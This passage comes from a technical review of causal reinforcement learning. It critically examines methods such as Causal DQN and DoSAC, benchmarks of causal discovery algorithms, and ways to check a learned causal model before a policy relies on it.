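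For a single rally, the lower limit is how often the expert plays the shot multiplied by the shot's recorded win rate. The table shows this limit for the invented example and for a variant in which the opponent is stuck in only 30% of rallies.

| Opponent stuck | Shot | Recorded win rate | True win rate | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Centre | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 50% | Corner | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
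| 30% | Centre | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 30% | Corner | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Each limit is valid because the true win rate is never below it. In the variant, ranking the shots by their limits gives the correct order, because the expert plays corner shots about twice as often as centre shots. In the original example, both shots are equally common and the learner still chooses the wrong one. Planning for the worst case therefore guarantees a minimum win rate, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will choose the best action.

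Over many steps, the lower bound on the return can become very low. Suppose the expert takes one action 90% of the time and always receives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the true return could be 100. If some state in the system is worth nothing, the lower bound is 0.9/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 8.

Li and colleagues tested the method on twelve Atari games with part of the screen hidden from the learner but not from the expert. After a million steps, Causal DQN averaged 1.04 times the expert's score. An ordinary DQN trained on the same kind of demonstrations averaged 0.10, and one trained by playing the masked games without demonstrations averaged 0.13. The table shows three of the games, two of them with a second expert.

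| Game | Expert's score | DQN, no demonstrations | DQN, demonstrations | Causal DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Boxing, second expert | 100.0 | −0.6 | −7.6 | −16.9 |
| Asterix | 3,081 | 650 | 429 | 2,587 |
| Asterix, second expert | 250,182 | 650 | 369 | 586 |

The gains are large, but they may not all come from correcting for confounding. On Pong, the DQN that played for itself had no confounded data and did just as badly as the one that learned from demonstrations, so confounding cannot be the only obstacle. The lower limit also favours actions that the expert takes often, so Causal DQN partly imitates the expert. The comparison included neither plain imitation nor conservative Q-learning, a standard method that lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control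 via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) argues that conservative Q-learning cannot handle hidden confounders, but nobody has shown how much of the gain on these games it would fail to achieve.

The second expert did not meet the theory's requirement that the expert take every action in every state at least occasionally. In Boxing, this expert fought in the right half of the ring, which the mask hid, so the visible half contained almost nothing to learn from. Causal DQN then scored lower than the DQN without demonstrations, but it reached the maximum score of 100 when the researchers hid the left half instead. In Asterix, Causal DQN also scored slightly lower than the DQN without demonstrations. The researchers suggest that the second expert alternated between equally good actions, which a policy with one fixed action per state cannot copy.

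The theory also assumes that the environment draws the hidden variable independently at every step. Pong violates this assumption because the opponent's paddle moves continuously. Causal DQN still won almost every point, which is encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover that result. The program also estimates the worst state from a random sample, which can miss the true worst state and set the limit too high. Finally, the detailed algorithm replaces some of the expert's actions with random ones, so some of the training data was free of confounding. A hospital that has only old records could not randomize actions in this way.

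*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* extends the approach to continuous actions and uses the confounded data more cautiously, by turning the limits into extra rewards for a learner. The learner then trains in the real environment, where its own experience can correct them.

### Adjusting for a reconstructed past

Vo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove the bias instead of bounding it. Their method, DoSAC, adds a backdoor adjustment to SAC. It assumes that hidden influences link the current state and action only through the previous state and action. Under that assumption, the corrected policy is

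π(a | do(s)) = average of p(a | s, past) over all pasts in the data

The policy sees only the current state, so one network guesses the previous state and action from it. A second network then chooses an action from the current state and that guess.

This procedure does not make the adjustment in the formula. Suppose a certain past precedes half of all recorded states but 80% of the records of state s. The formula gives that past a weight of 50%, while a network that predicts the past from s gives it 80%. If both networks are accurate, averaging with the predicted weights yields p(a | s), the uncorrected policy.

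The experiments do not test the adjustment either. Vo and colleagues simulate a hidden confounder by adding random noise to each action after the policy has chosen it. As they describe it, the noise does not influence that choice, so it acts like an unreliable motor. The table compares the average returns of SAC and DoSAC in tests without noise.

| Task | SAC, noise in training | DoSAC, noise in training | SAC, no noise | DoSAC, no noise |
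|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,553 | 2,252 | 496 | 3,502 |
| Humanoid | 1,079 | 2,361 | 2,285 | 3,630 |
| Walker2d | 652 | 3,984 | 944 | 2,272 |
| LunarLander | 271 | 282 | 273 | 274 |

DoSAC scored higher than SAC in every row, but the last two columns undermine the causal explanation. Vo and colleagues prove that DoSAC reduces to SAC when there is no confounder, so its advantage should disappear there, yet it grew on Ant and Humanoid. Something else in the design, such as the extra network or the randomness of the guessed past, probably explains at least part of the improvement.

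Both methods collapsed on Ant when they were trained without noise and tested with it, with DoSAC scoring −67 and SAC −47. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a guessed past may not be enough when the environment is very random or partly hidden, and that their method assumes the confounder behaves the same way over time. They leave confounders that persist or change from step to step for future work.

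## How can a learned causal model be checked before a policy relies on it?

Causal discovery algorithms still get many edges wrong, even on simulated data. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them on 1,200 simulated systems with known graphs. A thousand were synthetic systems with 10 to 100 variables, 100 imitated real processes such as wildfire smoke entering a home, and 100 contained scientific equations. In the main test, each algorithm received 1,000 rows of observational data.

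The table gives F1 scores for five of the methods. A score of 1 means a perfect graph. FoundCause is a neural network pretrained on data from other causal systems, and GIES searches for the graph with the best statistical score. The last row is a control that puts the variables in random order before fitting them to each other.

| Method | Synthetic systems | Imitated processes | Scientific equations |
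|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

FoundCause had the highest score in every column. If its precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.62 on a graph with 20 edges means it finds about 12 of them, misses 8 and reports 8 that don't exist. If it finds or misses each edge independently, it would find all of a three-edge chain that a policy depends on only about 24% of the time.

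NOTEARS, which supplies the graphs for CausalGDP and CAFE, scored no higher than random order. Its structural Hamming distance (SHD) on the imitated processes was lower, with 38 wrong edges against 93 for random order, but a method can get a fairly low SHD by proposing few edges. An empty graph has an SHD equal to the number of true edges, which is between 25 and 67 for these processes.

More rows of data helped only some methods. On systems with 30 variables, FoundCause's F1 score rose from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. NOTEARS and LiNGAM barely improved. Replacing 200 of the 1,000 rows with experimental data raised GIES's F1 score from 0.47 to 0.52 on the systems with scientific equations but left it at 0.48 on the synthetic ones.

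The ranking also changed on 13 real datasets. FoundCause fell to 0.21, and the best method reached only 0.39. Experts or earlier experiments supplied the reference graphs for these datasets, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in those graphs. Li and colleagues also warn that a pretrained method can score well on simulated systems because those systems resemble its training data.

Unlike these tables, a controller's records come in time order, which rules out arrows from later events to earlier ones and may make discovery easier. But a good controller can hide the effects it relies on, as the perfect thermostat did.

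### Graphs that depend on the units

Some methods for learning causal models do well on simulated data partly because of how the data are generated. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021), Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald showed that the variance of simulated variables tends to grow along the causal order, because each variable adds its own noise to what it inherits from its causes. A method that sorted the variables by variance and fitted each one to those before it performed as well as methods such as NOTEARS. Rescaling every variable to the same variance largely removed the advantage of NOTEARS and similar methods.

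The heated room example shows why. With the heater on in a random half of the hours, the room temperature R has a variance of 2 and the thermometer reading T has a variance of 3. NOTEARS searches for the graph that minimizes the total squared error plus a penalty on edge strengths. The table shows the total squared error, without the penalty, for each direction of the arrow between R and T.

| Scale of the thermometer | Total error for R → T | Total error for T → R | Direction chosen |
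|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 0.67 = 3.67 | correct |
| Units of two degrees | 2 + 0.25 = 2.25 | 0.75 + 0.67 = 1.42 | wrong |
| Both variables rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 | 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 | tie |

The thermometer works the same way in all three rows, so only the units determine the arrow's direction. An engineer can test for this by running the discovery algorithm again with heater power in watts instead of kilowatts. If an arrow reverses, its direction came from the units. Rescaling all the variables beforehand makes the result independent of units, but it doesn't supply the missing information about direction.

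Rescaling does not make simulated benchmarks safe either. In 2023, Reisach and other colleagues reported that the share of a variable's variance explained by the other variables also tends to rise along the causal order, and rescaling does not change this share. Li and colleagues mention newer ways of generating test systems that aim to reduce such patterns. NOTEARS scored low in their tests, which fits the 2021 finding, but they did not test the effect of scale separately.

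### Does good performance show that the model is right?

The true graph of a real system is usually unknown, so an engineer may want to judge the model by the policy's performance. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that this works under demanding conditions. An agent that has low regret after every one of a large set of changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model.

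In their setting, the agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, which plays the role of the reward. Regret is the expected utility lost on that decision. The changes are "local interventions", which alter a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing a thermometer at 25 degrees, adding 2 degrees to every reading, or swapping the values "on" and "off". The changes also include mixtures, which apply one intervention or another with given probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain.

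The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The decision affects the utility only directly, not through other variables. A weather forecaster meets this condition, because the forecast does not change the weather.
- The best policy depends on the environment. If one policy were optimal everywhere, an agent could perform well after every change without knowing anything about causes.

Under these assumptions, in "almost all" environments, the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and not its average. The set of variables must include all common causes, but the agent need not observe them all.

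The proof recovers probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Ceriscioli and Mohan give an example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* with two variables, A and B, each either 0 or 1. The agent earns 1 if its decision matches A. When B is 0, the probability p that A is 0 is 0.7. An observer wants to work out p from the agent's behaviour.

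1. The observer fixes B at 0. The agent chooses 0, because A is then more likely to be 0.
2. The observer fixes A at 1 instead, and the agent chooses 1.
3. The observer applies the first intervention with probability q and the second otherwise. Choosing 0 earns pq on average and choosing 1 earns 1 − pq, so an optimal agent switches when pq = 1/2.
4. The agent switches at q = 5/7, so p = 1/(2q) = 0.7.

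Repeating the procedure with B fixed at 1 gives a probability of only 0.1 that A is 0. The two probabilities differ, so B affects A.

An observer can recover the model less precisely from an agent with a small regret. If the agent can lose up to 0.05 in expected utility, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, and the observer can only place p between 0.67 and 0.74. If the probability with B at 1 were 0.66 instead of 0.1, the observer would place it between 0.63 and 0.69. This range overlaps with the first, so the observer could not tell whether B affects A.

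In the approximate version of the theorem, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the recovered graph may lack weak edges. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a model with small errors in its probabilities is enough to find policies whose regret is proportional to those errors. The agent's policies, taken together, therefore contain enough information to reconstruct a graph, but this does not mean that the agent stores one.

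In a single unchanged environment, the observer never sees the switch. If the agent in the example always chooses 0, the observer learns only that A is 0 at least half the time. Any probability from 0.5 to 1 fits, whether or not B affects A. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a related result for agents that act over time. An agent that cares only about the immediate outcome can be optimal without learning the probabilities of the next state.

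The number of changes to check is the main obstacle to using the theorem as a test. An on-off variable has four local rules: leave it alone, force it on, force it off, or swap the two. With 20 such variables, there are 4^20, or about a trillion, combinations, not counting mixtures of rules. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes still reveals part of the causal model. For example, if a heating policy keeps working with a stuck thermometer and in unusually cold weather, this is evidence about how it treats the sensor and the weather, but not about how well it would work with a weaker heater.

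### Agents that change their environment

The assumption that decisions have no indirect effects excludes nearly all control problems, since a controller gets its reward by changing the state. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version of the result that doesn't need this assumption. They also apply their method to multi-step problems in which the agent sees only part of the state.

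The method in their workshop paper requires an observer who knows the utility function and has access to the optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions. The observer must also already know which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities. In the heated room, that includes the heater's effect on the room temperature, which is the edge where an error would do the most harm. The method could therefore recover other parts of the model from the agent's behaviour, but it could not check this edge.

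The workshop paper's result also requires exactly optimal policies, which trained policies rarely are. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) describes an extension to policies with limited regret as work in progress. Without that extension, the result for control does not show how wrong a nearly optimal controller's causal model could be.

### Testing the model on new interventions

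A more direct check is to carry out an intervention that was not in the model's training data and compare the result with the model's prediction. But some interventions do not reveal the model's error. For example, in the reversed graph of the heated room, the thermometer reading T affects the room temperature R. Fitted to passive records, this graph gives the equation R = H + 0.5T, although the true effect of the heater H is 2 degrees per kilowatt.

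| Test | Reversed model | Correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Set the heater, then predict the room from heater and thermometer | average squared error 0.5 | average squared error 0.5 |
| Predict how much one more kilowatt warms the room, before reading the thermometer | 1 degree (wrong) | 2 degrees |
| Force the thermometer 10 degrees up with the heater off | room 5 degrees warmer (wrong) | room unchanged |

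The first test cannot distinguish the two models, because when the correct model also uses the thermometer reading, its best prediction of the room temperature is the same, H + 0.5T. The engineer therefore has to ask for a prediction of everything that follows from the intervention, using only what the controller would know when it acts.

Small effects also take many trials to detect. If the room's temperature varies randomly with a variance of 1 degree squared, distinguishing an effect of 1 degree from an effect of 2 at three standard errors takes 18 hours with the heater on and 18 with it off. Distinguishing effects that differ by 0.1 degrees takes 1,800 hours of each. A test with fewer trials could miss an error in a weak edge.

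Some experiments are too dangerous or expensive to run on the real system. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* describes how, before deployment, researchers compare learning algorithms in simulators built from earlier data, sometimes using several versions that reflect different assumptions. Researchers could use the same approach to test a policy under several causal graphs. However, if every version omits the same effect, the policy could pass in all of them and still fail in the real system.

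### Comparing discovery methods

If two algorithms find the same edge, the second result adds evidence only to the extent that the algorithms make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 70% of the time about whether an edge exists. If their errors are independent, they are right in 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, of the cases where they agree. If they always make the same errors, they always agree and are still right only 70% of the time.

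The algorithms GIES and LiNGAM work differently but have similar weaknesses, so their agreement may be weak evidence that a learned causal model is correct. Li and colleagues measured how much better or worse than expected each algorithm did on different kinds of mechanisms, and the two sets of results had a correlation of about 0.95. Both algorithms were relatively strong when effects were linear and relatively weak when effects involved thresholds. The correlation concerns average performance, so it does not show that the algorithms make errors on the same edges.

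AVICI, a pretrained method, showed the opposite pattern, so its agreement with LiNGAM would be more informative. Even these two methods can make the same error if neither allows for hidden confounders. CausalGDP's similar results with NOTEARS and DirectLiNGAM are therefore not evidence that either graph was right. Disagreement is easier to interpret because at least one algorithm must be wrong, and the engineer can test the edges where the graphs differ by experiment.

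### Watching the policy while it runs

During operation, an engineer can compare the return that the causal model predicts with an estimate learned from rewards alone. The bandit algorithm HAC-UCB does this and stops using its causal graph when the two estimates differ too much. The comparison gives little information about actions the policy never takes, and it can miss errors if both estimates come from the same confounded records. In the Pong example, a causal model that omitted the opponent and a value estimate made without a graph would both give the centre shot a win rate of 82%, when the correct rate is 50%.

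A gap between predicted and actual returns can take a long time to detect. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, detecting a difference of 2 from the prediction at three standard errors takes 225 episodes. An unstable system may fail before then. In the earlier example where deviations grow by 10% per step, a deviation becomes 100 times as large in 49 steps. A controller therefore also needs an alarm that responds to the state itself, for example when the temperature leaves a safe range, and a backup policy that can recover from there.

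Comparing predicted with actual return can also raise false alarms. In Lobel and Parr's two-state system, the model badly underestimated the return, but this error did not reduce the return the agent earned. A large gap shows that the model is wrong about the return, but not that another policy would do better.

### What a corruption test should report

Deliberately damaging the causal graph measures how much the policy depends on it, not whether the original graph is right. If the return barely changes, the policy may tolerate errors in the graph, or it may ignore the graph, as the policy evaluated in CausalNav did. Telling these apart requires comparisons with the unguided baseline and with a random graph that has the same number of edges.

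The results should list missing, extra and reversed edges separately, since their ranking depends on whether the policy re-estimates edge strengths. Corruption tests can vary an edge's strength by multiplying it by 1 − q, a scale similar to one in Ghosh. One of Ghosh's tests blends three predictors, where q = 0 gives the true dynamics, q = 1 gives a predictor that always returns the average, and q = 2 gives one with the wrong sign. Ghosh used that test to check an error measure, not a policy, and ran it with a single random seed. In the heated room, the effect of 2 degrees per kilowatt becomes 1 at q = 0.5, 0 at q = 1 (a missing edge) and −2 at q = 2.

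Random damage may be milder than the errors that discovery algorithms make, so the researcher should also learn some of the damaged graphs from fewer records. FoundCause's F1 fell from 0.64 with 1,000 records to 0.43 with 100, which suggests that this can produce realistic errors of different severity. If an algorithm's accuracy barely changes with the amount of data, the researcher would have to omit a common cause from the records instead.

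Averages can hide the most serious failures. If 19 damaged graphs each reduce the return by 1% and the 20th makes the policy lose the entire return, the average loss is about 6%, which looks like graceful degradation. Tests should therefore report the worst result and the graph that caused it.

Finding the worst case can take a systematic search. Consider ten state variables with 15 edges, at most one between any two variables. There are 15 edges to remove, 15 to reverse and 60 to add, so a researcher can try all 90 single errors. But there are about 4,000 pairs of errors. If only one pair destabilises the system, as two missing couplings did in the earlier example, a random sample of 20 pairs has about a 0.5% chance of including it. Starting with pairs that add or remove a feedback loop would improve the odds.

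The length of each run matters for the same reason. If an error makes deviations grow by 1% per step, they are 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. In a 100-step run, the error could look like a mild loss of performance. For linear systems, the researcher can calculate the largest eigenvalue instead. For other systems, the runs should be at least as long as the policy will operate without a reset.

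None of the experiments discussed so far meets all these requirements. The CAFE results cover four levels of graph error, and Michiels and colleagues tested all three types of wrong edge, but neither method controls a system. The CausalGDP test involves control, but it includes only one level of damage, the size of which was not measured, and no random graph.

### Evidence from real deployments

The January 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* reports no known online deployment that explicitly used a causal graph to learn faster. Before such a deployment, it recommends that researchers state and justify the graph's assumptions, test how sensitive the results are to them, and show that the graph measurably reduces the data needed. The research evidence comes mostly from simulations. For example, all eleven test environments that da Costa Cunha and colleagues built for causal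 reinforcement learning are simulated.

The survey includes an early causal graph that researchers drew for the fifth deployment of HeartSteps, a mobile health app that encourages physical activity. That deployment is still in preparation. The first was for sedentary adults, the next two were for adults with high blood pressure, and the fourth was for adults with obesity. A graph that fits one of these groups may not fit another, so passing a check in one deployment doesn't show that the graph is right for the next.

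Medical settings also limit what researchers can correct during a clinical trial. According to the survey, they often have to specify the whole learning algorithm beforehand and cannot change it partway through without invalidating the results. They could still use a method that repairs its graph or switches to an unguided policy, but only if the plan already included the rule for doing so. They also cannot measure regret directly, because nobody knows how well the best policy would have performed.

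Checks that rely on data from an earlier deployment can be misleading. The survey cites work by Guo and Xu on LinUCB, a bandit algorithm that assumes rewards are a linear function of the observed features. When that assumption is wrong, repeated runs in the same environment can settle on different choices for the same situation, and standard estimates from the resulting data may not be replicable. A causal effect estimated from a single deployment could therefore partly reflect the choices the algorithm happened to settle on in that run.
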